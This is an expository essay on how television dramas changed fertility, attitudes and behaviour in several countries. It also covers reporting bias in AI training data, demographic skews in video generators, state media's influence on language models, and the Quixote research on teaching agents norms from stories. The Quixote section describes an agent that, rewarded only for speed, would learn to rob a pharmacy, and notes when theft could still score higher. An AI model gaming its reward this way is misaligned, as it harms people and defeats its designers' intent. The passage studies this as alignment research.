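Here $y_{at}$ is the outcome in area $a$ and year $t$, and $G_{at}$ is 1 if the area has the signal that year and 0 if not. $X_{at}$ stands for measured characteristics such as wealth, $\mu_a$ for lasting differences between areas, $\lambda_t$ for influences shared by all areas in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{at}$ for the remaining variation. $\beta$ is the effect of the signal.

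The districts can differ, but the parallel trends assumption requires that they would have changed at the same pace without television. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they check whether the districts were changing at the same pace before the signal came. The estimate is also wrong if a new road or power line arrived along with the signal, or if people in the unserved district were watching at relatives' homes in the served one.

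Economists recognised a further problem with staggered arrival only after they had published most of this research. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that the usual regression also compares districts that get the signal later with districts that already have it. This distorts the estimate if the effect is still growing in the early districts.

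### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no policy of reducing births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same decades, the Rede Globo network spread across the country with its *novelas*, soap operas that most Brazilians watched in the evening. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) tested whether the novelas contributed to the decline.

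Families in the novelas were small. In 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) explain in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, an earlier version of the research, that a novela usually follows four or five families, and the audience would lose track of the characters if those families were large. The stories did not explicitly promote family planning.

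Globo's signal covered 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. It reached the richer parts of the country first, where birth rates were already lower, so a simple comparison of areas with and without the signal could exaggerate its effect. But governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had no obvious connection with births, and the regression controls for lasting differences between areas.

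The researchers worked out when women had given birth from the ages of the children living with them in the 1991 census. According to the published results quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had about the same effect. Globo's arrival accounts for roughly 7% of the national decline in fertility.

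The effect was larger among women who were poorer, less educated or older. The 2008 version shows no reliable effect below age 25, a fall of 0.9 percentage points from 13.5% at ages 25 to 34, and a fall of 0.7 points from 5.7% at ages 35 to 44. Women seem to have stopped having children earlier without starting later.

Births did not fall unusually in the ten years before the Globo signal arrived, and areas that would get it by the next census did not yet have lower fertility. Births dropped soon after the signal arrived and stayed at about the same lower level. This steadiness makes Goodman-Bacon's problem less worrying here, since it arises when effects change over time.

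It is harder to show that the novelas, rather than television in general, were responsible. People did notice the novelas. A leading character's name was among the twenty most popular names for children born that year in 33% of areas with the signal, against 8.5% of areas without it. But parents can choose a character's name for their baby without wanting a family the same size as the character's.

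The better evidence comes from changes in the stories. Globo's effect was about 0.45 points for most women but 0.75 for those within four years of a leading character's age. It was also larger in years after a novela whose heroine rose in society. Characters' ages and fortunes varied from season to season, so a steady social trend is unlikely to explain either pattern.

La Ferrara and colleagues also looked at a rival network, SBT, which relied on imported programmes, including Mexican soap operas. They found that SBT had no significant effect on births, and suggest that Brazilians saw less of themselves in its characters. I don't think this comparison is strong evidence. In areas without Globo, the estimate for SBT was a fall of 0.40 points with a standard error of 0.37, which is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as Globo's.

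The census recorded births, not opinions, so the study doesn't show what the women thought. La Ferrara and colleagues describe suggestive evidence from a small focus group in 1994, in which women made pictures of television families and ordinary ones. The television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary families were poor and unhappy and had more children. The women knew that most families were bigger than those on television, although cultivation theory might predict that they would be mistaken about this descriptive norm. They may have learned from television that small families live well.

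### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used a survey that asked women in India for their opinions. The interviews took place from 2001 to 2003 in 180 villages across five parts of the country, and 21 of the villages got cable television during that time. After cable arrived, women thought wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and had more say in household decisions. They also had fewer pregnancies, and more young girls were enrolled in school. Some of these changes appeared within a year. Jensen and Oster suggest that cable showed village women the more independent lives of women in cities.

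Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results, but they found that these apply to fewer people than the original paper implies. The survey asked whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she cooks badly or neglects the children. Cable reduced the number of situations that women accepted by 0.32 among those with some schooling. Among those with none, who were 54% of the sample, the reduction was only

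$$0.32 - 0.26 = 0.06$$

The effect on women's say in decisions shrank in much the same way. Women without schooling watched less television, but many still watched. Among those with no set at home, 38% in villages with cable watched at least once a week, compared with 7% in villages without it. So lack of exposure is at most part of the explanation.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also discovered that one of the six questions was misreported in the published paper. It was described there as being about a wife whose family fails to give the expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money, because a suspected dowry murder was in the news. Without this question, the average effect falls from 0.16 to 0.11 situations and is only marginally significant. Cable made no difference to the share of women who rejected beating in all six situations.

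In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, Berk Özler, an economist there, criticized an earlier version of the reanalysis. He thought dropping the item with the strongest effect looked arbitrary, and he counted 54 tests in a single table, enough for a few to look significant by chance. He also quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of constructing the index made the result insignificant.

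Jensen and Oster have the better argument about the index, because the substituted question is still about whether beating is acceptable, even if the paper misdescribed it. The gap between women with and without schooling is a more serious problem, because it is nearly three times its standard error. The evidence on girls' schooling is weak, since it depends on how one assembles the data. Only 21 villages changed status, so the study could detect small effects only by luck.

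The survey did not record which programmes people watched, so it is evidence about cable television and only indirectly about drama. It also cannot fully separate opinions from norms. A woman who has seen television heroines object to a beating may have changed her mind, or may have learned what an educated interviewer expects to hear. The fall in pregnancies is harder to explain as women giving the expected answer.

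### The dispute over a reality show

MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, first broadcast in the United States in June 2009, is a reality series that follows pregnant teenagers through quarrels, money trouble and sleepless nights. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the show and its spin-offs reduced teenage births by 4.3% by the end of 2010, about a quarter of the total fall over that period.

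MTV's *16 and Pregnant* reached the whole country at once, so Kearney and Levine could not compare areas that got the show earlier with areas that got it later. They instead compared places where MTV had already been popular with places where it had not. They did not compare places by viewing of the show itself because that might depend on local interest in teenage pregnancy. Their estimate is right only if teenage births in both kinds of place would have changed at the same pace without the show.

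Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018) argue in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* that teenage births would have fallen at different rates in areas where MTV was more and less popular, whatever the channel had shown. From 2005 to 2010, teenage births fell by 1.9% a year among white Americans, 2.9% among black Americans and 6.3% among Hispanic Americans. In the quarter of media markets where MTV was least popular, 7.6% of women were black, compared with 20.3% in the quarter where it was most popular. When Jaeger and colleagues let trends vary with each area's ethnic make-up and unemployment, the estimated effect of *16 and Pregnant* shrank to about a tenth of its original size. They also found an apparent effect in years before the show existed.

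In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), their reply to an earlier draft of the critique, Kearney and Levine pointed out that the critics had reproduced their results. They saw no sign of diverging trends between 2005 and 2010, the years they had studied, and argued that a spurious effect in one earlier period does not rule out a real break when the show began. They also said that their result held under nearly every other reasonable specification.

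Their evidence also included a rise in Google searches and tweets about birth control when the show was on. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found that this link disappeared or reversed once they included weeks without new episodes.

I find the critics more convincing. An estimate that falls by nine-tenths after a sensible adjustment is not a safe basis for saying that a television show prevented thousands of births. The programme may still have had an effect, but this comparison cannot measure it. The criticism also doesn't count much against the Brazilian and Indian studies, which Jaeger and colleagues consider stronger than this one because the signal reached different places at different times.

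### A radio drama in Rwanda

Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends. The economist Blattman notes that Elizabeth Levy Paluck used random assignment in Rwanda, a decade after the 1994 genocide. She studied *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two neighbouring villages whose quarrel over land and favouritism turns violent. The villages stand in for Hutu and Tutsi, whom the programme does not name. A young man and woman from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

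Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, randomly assigned about a dozen communities to hear either this drama or a popular soap opera about health. Groups of neighbours met every month for a year to listen to the latest episodes together. Both sets of groups met equally often and heard a serial, so any difference between them should come from what the serial was about.

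The drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, such as whether its explanation of how mass violence begins is correct. But they perceived social norms differently. They agreed more strongly than the health listeners that people should let their children marry into other groups, and that someone who disagrees should say so.

The groups also behaved differently. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of recordings to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand the stereo and recordings straight to a local leader, while those that had heard *Musekeweya* argued more about what to do and were more inclined to manage the stereo together. This is more persuasive than another questionnaire would have been, because nobody was asking them for an opinion.

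People can change their view of a norm without changing their own beliefs. Suppose a mother has no objection to her son marrying a girl from the other group but thinks the neighbours would be appalled. She listens to the drama with those neighbours, and they cheer for the couple. Her own opinion hasn't changed, but she now thinks she could act on it. A mother who does object may keep quiet because she now thinks her neighbours approve of such marriages.

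With so few communities, one or two unusual villages could have influenced the averages. The result also may not hold everywhere, since the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues found that the average effect of entertainment on perceived norms was close to zero. The Rwandan study shows that perceived norms can change without a change in private beliefs, but not that they usually do.

### Later trials

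MTV also produces *Shuga*, a drama about young Africans, sex and HIV. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, randomly assigned young adults in Nigerian cities to watch either *Shuga* or a drama without an educational message. The *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV and viewed people living with it more favourably. Six to nine months later, they were twice as likely as the other group to have been tested for HIV, and fewer of the women tested positive for a sexually transmitted infection.

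The trial also tested whether norms explained the drama's effects. Telling some viewers what other young people thought of the issues in the drama made no significant difference, and neither did watching with friends. Banerjee and his colleagues concluded that *Shuga* had worked mainly by informing people. That is nearly the opposite of Paluck's result, perhaps because an HIV test, unlike a marriage, doesn't require the neighbours' approval or even their knowledge.

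Blair, Littman and Paluck (2019), in *Motivating the Adoption of New Community-Minded Behaviors*, tested a feature film about corruption in 106 Nigerian communities. In one version, characters report corrupt officials by text message, and the film gives a number that viewers can use. The comparison version left out the reporting. The researchers also sent a mass text message that made reporting easier. The film and the mass text led 1,181 people to send a text, 241 of them with a concrete report of corruption. These numbers are small for 106 communities, but hardly anyone had been reporting before. Like the Brazilian census, they measure what people did rather than whether their beliefs changed.

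In Uganda, Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020) showed villagers short dramas about domestic violence during intermissions at a film festival, and reported the results in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*. More than 10,000 people in 112 villages attended. Months later, viewers found violence against women no less acceptable than other villagers did, but they were more willing to report it, and fewer women said they had suffered it. The Rwandan study also found a change in conduct without a change in the underlying attitude.

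| Programme | Personal beliefs and attitudes | Perceived norms | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globo novelas, Brazil | Not measured | Not measured | Fewer births |
| Cable television, India | Less acceptance of beating, mainly among women with schooling | Not measured separately | Fewer pregnancies; school enrolment doubtful |
| *Musekeweya*, Rwanda | Little change | Changed | More open debate and shared control |
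| *Shuga*, Nigeria | Better knowledge and attitudes | Extra information about peers made no difference | More HIV tests |
| Corruption film, Nigeria | Not the main outcome | Not the main outcome | More reports by text |
| Short dramas, Uganda | No change in acceptance of violence | Not the main outcome | Fewer women reporting violence at home |

Sometimes behaviour does not change. *Empowering Poor People through Public Information?* (Ravallion, van de Walle and colleagues, 2015) tested a film that told villagers in Bihar, India, about their legal right to paid public work. Viewers learned about the scheme and thought it was working better in their village, but they did not get more work from it, since knowing about the right was little help where local officials had no jobs to give.

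The effect of radio can depend on what is broadcast. In *The Media or the Message?*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2021) studied a long radio campaign for family planning in Burkina Faso that included short dramatised scenes. They gave radios to some women who had none. In areas with the campaign, these women became more likely to use modern contraception. In areas without it, they became less likely to, and their views of women's roles became more traditional. This is better evidence that content matters than the comparison between Globo and SBT, because the researchers assigned both the radios and the campaign at random.

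### What the successful dramas shared

Most of these dramas had characters who resembled their audience. *Shuga* is about young people in African cities, *Musekeweya* is about villagers, and Globo set its novelas in places that Brazilians recognised. Only the Brazilian study tested whether resemblance mattered, by comparing women who were close in age to a heroine with women who were not. The result agrees with the Chicago study of television violence, in which children who identified with aggressive characters were more aggressive as adults.

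The characters' choices also had consequences that viewers could see. A heroine with few children grew rich, and a young man who put off an HIV test made his girlfriend ill. The consequences need not be realistic. Few Brazilian women who stopped at two children can have become that rich. Producers of educational drama choose consequences to teach something. Globo's writers mostly wanted a manageable cast, but their stories seem to have changed behaviour anyway.

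Repetition may not be essential. Brazilians watched novelas for years and Rwandans listened for one, but the *Shuga* viewers saw a single season over a few sittings, and the Ugandan dramas were only minutes long. Repetition may matter more for some outcomes than others. A few episodes can tell someone where to get a test, but changing how many children people want might take longer. This is a guess, because no trial here varied the number of episodes while keeping the story the same.

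Discussion is the most uncertain of the four. Rwandans talked about the drama a good deal, and Paluck thought that this helped to change their sense of what others accepted. She then tested discussion directly in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. *Is It Better Not to Talk?* (2010) compared regions that heard only a soap opera about tolerance with regions that also heard a talk show urging listeners to discuss it. The talk show got people talking, but it left them less tolerant and less willing to help groups they disliked. Listeners can learn a norm from their neighbours' disapproval of the couple just as well as from their approval.

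The effects also do not seem to spread far beyond the audience. Banerjee and his colleagues found no significant change in the behaviour of viewers' friends who had not seen *Shuga*. In a companion paper on the Ugandan films, *A Placebo Design to Detect Spillovers from an Education-Entertainment Experiment in Uganda* (2020), Wilke, Green and Cooper found little sign of changed attitudes among villagers who had not watched. To change a whole country's habits, a drama probably has to get most of the country to watch, as Globo's dramas did.

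## Event frequencies in training data: reporting bias since 2013

An AI model trained to predict text or video learns how often things appear in its training data, which can be very different from how often they happen. This gap is called reporting bias. Fiction contributes to it, but so do news, conversation and home video, because people tend to record or mention what is unusual.

### More murder than breathing

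Early programs that gathered general knowledge from text counted statements, on the assumption that the most frequent were the most likely to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, checked such counts against everyday facts, using about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Taken literally, these counts would mean that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

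The result depends partly on the method. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences, recorded breathing more often than murder, in part because it discarded mentions of murder that named no victim. But it also extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons. Speakers leave out what their listeners already know, and they talk about what people find interesting. Crashes show how large the effect can be:

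| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The mentions include crashes in other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough guide. Even so, plane crashes received more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

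Language models do more than count, and can infer some facts that nobody states. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models' scores were closer than the raw counts to the real frequency of some everyday acts, such as blinking and eating. But they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did. These models were small by present standards, and their scores are not quite probabilities. Still, the results suggest that a model's estimates can be further from reality than its training data.

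### From the real rate to the learned rate

The size of the distortion follows from two quantities. Let $p_i$ be the real rate of one type of event, as a share of all $N$ events, and let $s_i$ be its selection weight, the chance that someone films such an event and keeps the footage. The collection will then contain about $N p_i s_i$ events of that type. Dividing by the total for all types gives the event's share of the collection:

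$$q_i = \frac{N p_i s_i}{\sum_j N p_j s_j} = \frac{p_i s_i}{\sum_j p_j s_j}$$

$N$ cancels, so collecting more footage in the same way does not change the distortion. Only the ratios between the weights matter. In fiction, where nobody films a real event, the weight measures how much writers favour one type of event over another, relative to how often each occurs in real life.

Training pushes a model towards $q$, not $p$. Suppose a model gives probability $m$ to an event that makes up a share $q$ of its data. Under the usual penalty for such predictions, its average error is

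$$L(m) = -q \ln m - (1-q)\ln(1-m)$$

The slope of this curve is zero at $m = q$, where the error is smallest. A diffusion model has a different error formula, but a perfectly trained one also generates events in the same proportions as its data.

The following figures are hypothetical. Shootings occur in 1 of every 10,000 police encounters, and television drama is 500 times likelier to show an encounter with a shooting than one without. The share of shootings among police encounters in drama is then

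$$q = \frac{0.0001 \times 500}{0.0001 \times 500 + 0.9999 \times 1} = \frac{0.05}{1.0499} \approx 4.8\%$$

Now mix the drama with real footage and remove the labels. If 30% of the police encounters in the collection come from drama and the rest are perfectly representative, the model learns

$$0.3 \times 4.76\% + 0.7 \times 0.01\% \approx 1.4\%$$

This is more than 140 times the real rate, and almost every shooting in the collection comes from the drama. Reducing drama to 3% of the encounters would still leave the learned rate about 15 times too high. The example also treats the real footage as more representative than it is, since people rarely upload uneventful traffic stops. If shootings were 50 times more common in the real footage than in actual encounters, the learned rate in the 30% mix would rise to about 1.8%.

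Human viewers also overestimate how common some events are when television shows them often, but they know that a drama is invented and can partly discount it. A model can do the same only if something in its training data distinguishes drama from real footage.

### Telling drama from real footage

If every drama clip in the same example carries a reliable cue, such as a caption naming the series, the model can learn separate rates for clips with and without the cue. Its error is smallest when it learns a rate of 4.8% for drama and 0.01% for real footage. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre, and a genre cue lets a model account for that variation.

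The cue has to be very reliable, though. Imagine that the only cue is background music, which accompanies 90% of the drama clips and 10% of the real ones, whether or not anyone shoots. Drama then makes up about 4.5% of the clips without music, and the rate that the model learns for those clips is

$$0.045 \times 4.76\% + 0.955 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.23\%$$

That is a sixth of the rate in the unlabelled mix, but still 23 times the real rate. Even a perfect cue helps only if the model treats what it sees in use as real footage. If a robot's camera footage looked like a police drama, the model might apply the drama's rate.

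Engineers could also correct the rates directly by making some clips count for less in training. If each clip counts in proportion to $1/s_i$, the selection weights cancel and the learned rate returns to $p_i$. In the drama example, 500 shootings appear for every 9,999 other encounters. If each shooting counts for 1/500 of an ordinary clip, the 500 together count as one clip, which restores the rate of 1 in 10,000.

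The right weights are hard to know. Police records might supply them for shootings, but nobody keeps statistics on how often detectives shout at suspects. Reweighting also can't add events that nobody filmed. It changes how often shootings appear in the training data but not how dramas portray them, so the hero's bullets would still rarely hit a bystander.

### What captions leave out

The same bias affects vision-language models, which learn to connect pictures with words, usually from captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) predicted that people who write captions would leave out four kinds of information: where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. For example, someone might caption a photograph "a cat and a dog" without adding that the cat is on the left or that there are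 no other animals.

To test this, they searched large collections of captions for words such as "left of", "not" and "before". They then checked samples by hand, because "jeans under $25" says nothing about the position of the jeans. Their estimates of how many captions, in per cent, really contained each kind of information were:

| Collection | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
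| LAION-2B, from the web | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO, by paid annotators | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data, partly written by AI | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The versions differed in size and in how much LAION data they were trained on. On questions about position with four possible answers, the five main designs scored between 26% and 31%, where guessing would give 25%. More computing power improved counting somewhat and questions about absence very slightly, but did not help with position or time. A larger set of ordinary captions has the same gaps, just as $N$ cancels in the selection formula. Adding translated captions from other languages did not fix the problem either, and scores for position and counting fell.

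These results apply to adding more of the same data and don't establish a limit on what AI can do. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored about 97% on both position and time but only 65% on absence. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved through scale or better examples.

Annotators supplied the missing information far more often when asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had them caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's instructions, two captions mentioned time and two mentioned absence. When the instructions asked for position, number, time and absence, 44 captions mentioned time and 52 mentioned absence. Requiring longer captions without specifying their content produced more about position and number but nothing about time or absence.

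They also trained one model further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is modest, and they tested this only for counting, but it came from changing the data mix without adding more data.

### What a camera leaves out

Video fixes many of these omissions. Film of two people talking shows them breathing and blinking, and it shows who is on the left and what happens next, even if no one mentions it. Gordon and Van Durme suggested in 2013 that programs might learn mundane acts by sampling video.

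People choose where to point a camera, when to switch it on and which clips to keep. Hardly anyone uploads all eight hours of a police officer's quiet shift, and editors cut from the arrest to the interrogation, leaving out the drive and the paperwork. A video model could therefore learn exactly how people move during a shooting and still badly overestimate how often shootings happen.

Two studies offer some direct evidence of selection in pictures. Kamath and colleagues examined why captions rarely counted beyond two and found that few of the photographs contained more than two of anything. Walsh, writing for the University of California, describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images and videos in which women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupations and social roles, with the largest gap in high-status jobs. The researchers consider this a distortion of reality.

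### Skews in what video generators show

Researchers can partly test what video generators have learned by writing prompts that ask for clips of a worker without specifying the person's sex, then comparing the results with employment figures. Captions and later tuning also affect the results, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the footage.

For *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, a small early audit, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's Sora twelve prompts and made ten videos from each. Every nurse and secretary was a woman, nearly all the chief executives were men, and doctors were fairly evenly split between men and women. When the prompt said that the chief executive "could be male or female", all ten were men.

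Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, tested 17 occupations with 30 videos each. They used software to score whether each job's videos were more similar to videos of men or women. These scores correlated at 0.93 with the real percentage of men in each job, and similar scores for race correlated at 0.83 with the percentage of white workers.

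Such high correlations do not mean that Sora shows the right proportions, because a generator that showed only men in every mostly male job and only women in the rest would also produce a high correlation. In the five jobs that Sun and colleagues chose for their association with Black workers, the videos still leaned towards white people on average.

Actual percentages are more informative. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, audited Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo. According to LawNext's *AI Video Tools Depict Lawyers and Judges as Women at Far Lower Rates Than Real Life* (2026), women made up 21.62% of the lawyers in the videos, compared with 41.2% of real American lawyers. The selection formula gives the relative weight that would produce this difference:

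$$\frac{s_{\text{women}}}{s_{\text{men}}} = \frac{0.2162/0.7838}{0.412/0.588} \approx 0.39$$

The generators behaved as if a female lawyer were about two-fifths as likely as a male lawyer to enter the training data and then appear in the output. Newer models do not reliably do better. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates still images. The average shortfall of women was 27 percentage points in the oldest version, 31 in the third and 20 in the newest. Women are 48% of American scientists in the employment figures the paper used, but at most 18% of the scientists in the images.

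The training footage is one likely cause. *VABench* (2025) reported that Veo 3, from an American company, mostly generated people who looked white, while Seedance, from an Asian developer, mostly generated people who looked Asian. It suggested that this might reflect the training data, which it could not examine. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers before the model generates video, is another possible cause. *FAIRT2V* (2026) found gender leanings for 16 occupations in one such encoder.

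Later tuning can add to the skew. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied alignment tuning, in which engineers adjust a trained generator so that a reward model scores its output higher. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of images. Cai and colleagues compared two video generators with their tuned versions, using prompts such as "an East Asian person is baking cookies" for 42 activities and seven ethnic groups. Three vision-language models classified the people in the videos, and their gender labels closely matched those of human judges.

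Tuning raised the share of men shown from 74% to 76% in one pair and from 88% to 92% in the other. When the prompt gave no ethnicity, all four generators showed mostly white people, and tuning slightly increased this in one pair and reduced it in the other. Cai and colleagues measured these skews against equal shares rather than real life, so their results don't show whether tuning moved the generators further from the truth about any particular activity.

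The annotators who compared the images may have introduced some of the skew. In one of the two datasets Cai and colleagues examined, annotators preferred the picture of a man for 18 of 26 activities, and in the other they preferred the picture of a woman for 11 of 18. When Cai and colleagues tuned a generator with reward models that favoured men or women, its output shifted accordingly. Tuning in effect applies another set of selection weights after pretraining.

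Developers can also overcorrect. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) asked four language models to invent workers in 41 occupations. The share of White workers was 31 percentage points lower than in the American workforce, and women were generally overrepresented. Post-training is one possible reason. A general instruction to avoid bias also doesn't give a model the real rates. When Sun and colleagues added one to Sora's prompts, the output shifted towards women and Black people for every job, including jobs such as nursing that Sora already associated with women.

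Most audits count who appears but don't measure what those people do. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) came closer to testing scripts, using a few Sora and Veo videos based on stereotypes, such as the idea that blind people depend on others. It found the stereotypes in dialogue and in the course of events as well as in people's appearance. No known audit has compared how often generators show violence with how often it happens in real life. Commercial generators also refuse some violent prompts, so violence might be rare in their output even if the underlying models learned a high rate of it.

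### Who controls the source material

Selection can also be deliberate. The Chinese state gives newspapers scripted articles to print and censors criticism, which raises the selection weight of favourable text and lowers that of unfavourable text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the effect on language models through six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

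In CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, about 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched state-coordinated news. That is roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material in. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

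The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2, a model whose parameters are public. Waight and colleagues gave it further pretraining on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects, so training on more Chinese doesn't fully explain the result. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy, whereas the original called it an autocracy. However, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* notes that recently added documents tend to have more influence, so the same articles might matter less in ordinary pretraining.

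The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese one more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Like the genre cue in the police example, language seems to let a model learn different answers from different sources.

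They found the same pattern in other countries. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models favoured the government more in the local language where the press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the analysis with newer models and 38 countries and found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. The experiment with Llama 2 matters because people in those countries might also write more favourably about their governments for other reasons.

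Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a great deal of material, phrases its main ideas consistently, and works in a language with little other text. Television drama arguably meets similar conditions for some scenes. Studios have made thousands of police interrogation scenes that follow much the same pattern, and the public sees few real interrogations. Drama could therefore plausibly dominate what a video model learns about interrogations, but the evidence from state media concerns language models' output about politics, not how an agent behaves.

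## Machines taught norms from stories, from 2016

In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, two computer scientists at Georgia Tech, proposed using fiction to teach machines how to behave. Nobody can list everything a machine should avoid, but *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* suggested that a machine could learn a culture's unwritten rules from its stories.

The proposal assumes that heroes mostly behave as their society thinks people should. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, expected to find values in scenes from a restaurant meal to saving the world, and listed film and television as possible sources. He also recognised what amounts to reporting bias. A news story about a bank robbery includes the details that made that robbery unusual, so a machine that learned from such stories would miss what most robberies have in common. His solution was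 to ask people for typical stories.

### Fetching a prescription

A 2016 Georgia Tech press release about Quixote, Riedl and Harrison's system, gives the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. Robbing the pharmacy is faster than queuing and paying, so a robot rewarded only for bringing back the medicine will learn to rob it. Quixote also rewards the robot for doing what people in stories do.

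The method starts with many short accounts of the same event. Contributors put one event and one verb in each sentence, according to DARPA, the American defence research agency that helped to fund the work, and software groups sentences with similar meanings. The software then compares the accounts to build a plot graph:

$$G = \langle E, P, M \rangle$$

$E$ is the set of events, $P$ lists which events must come before which others, and $M$ lists pairs of events that never occur in the same story. The software works out all the stories the graph permits and arranges them as a branching tree. The agent tracks its place in the tree and earns a reward for each action that moves the story forward.

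Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested this in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent could steal things or get them honestly. Its reward for each step was

$$R = \begin{cases} 10\,w_e & \text{if the step reaches the next story event } e \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $w_e$ is the share of stories that contain the event. Suppose, using invented figures, that theft takes 10 steps, and that only leaving the house belongs to a story. Theft then earns 10 − 9 = 1 point. If the honest route takes 40 steps, including eight story events worth 8 points each, it earns 64 − 32 = 32.

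After 200,000 practice rounds, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and took them home. The clinic refused a prescription a quarter of the time, in which case the agent tried the doctor. If the doctor refused too, the agent bought weaker drugs that needed no prescription.

Harrison and Riedl had drawn this plot graph by hand and included only honest routes. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to follow such a graph, but not that software can extract good conduct from stories. The reward also had no special penalty for theft, which lost the agent one point, the same as a wasted step. If the bank were far enough away, the agent would lose more points walking there than it gained in rewards, and stealing would again score higher.

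### A robbery by the book

Harrison and Riedl used stories written by people in *Learning From Stories* (2016). Sixty online workers described how a bank robbery would go, with a robber called John and a teller called Sally. The agent controlled John, Sally and the police in a virtual bank and could choose from 97 actions.

Without the stories, the agent had the police arrest John before he had taken anything when it was rewarded for ending the scene. When it was rewarded for escaping with the money, it had John open the cash register himself and leave without dealing with anyone. Once it had the stories, and people had matched their events to the available actions by hand, the agent acted out a robbery that followed one of the plots.

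Results were less reliable when software did the matching. At a strict setting, the software found no match for any police action, so the agent learned a robbery without police. At a loose setting, it matched many unrelated events to John showing Sally his gun, so this single action earned the rewards for all of them.

Quixote therefore reproduces whatever is typical in its stories, including crimes. On the radio programme Science Friday in 2016, the host, Ira Flatow, objected to Riedl that a machine watching television would think everything was about shooting. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out the most common patterns, which tend to be the values a society cherishes, and that antiheroes are a small minority.

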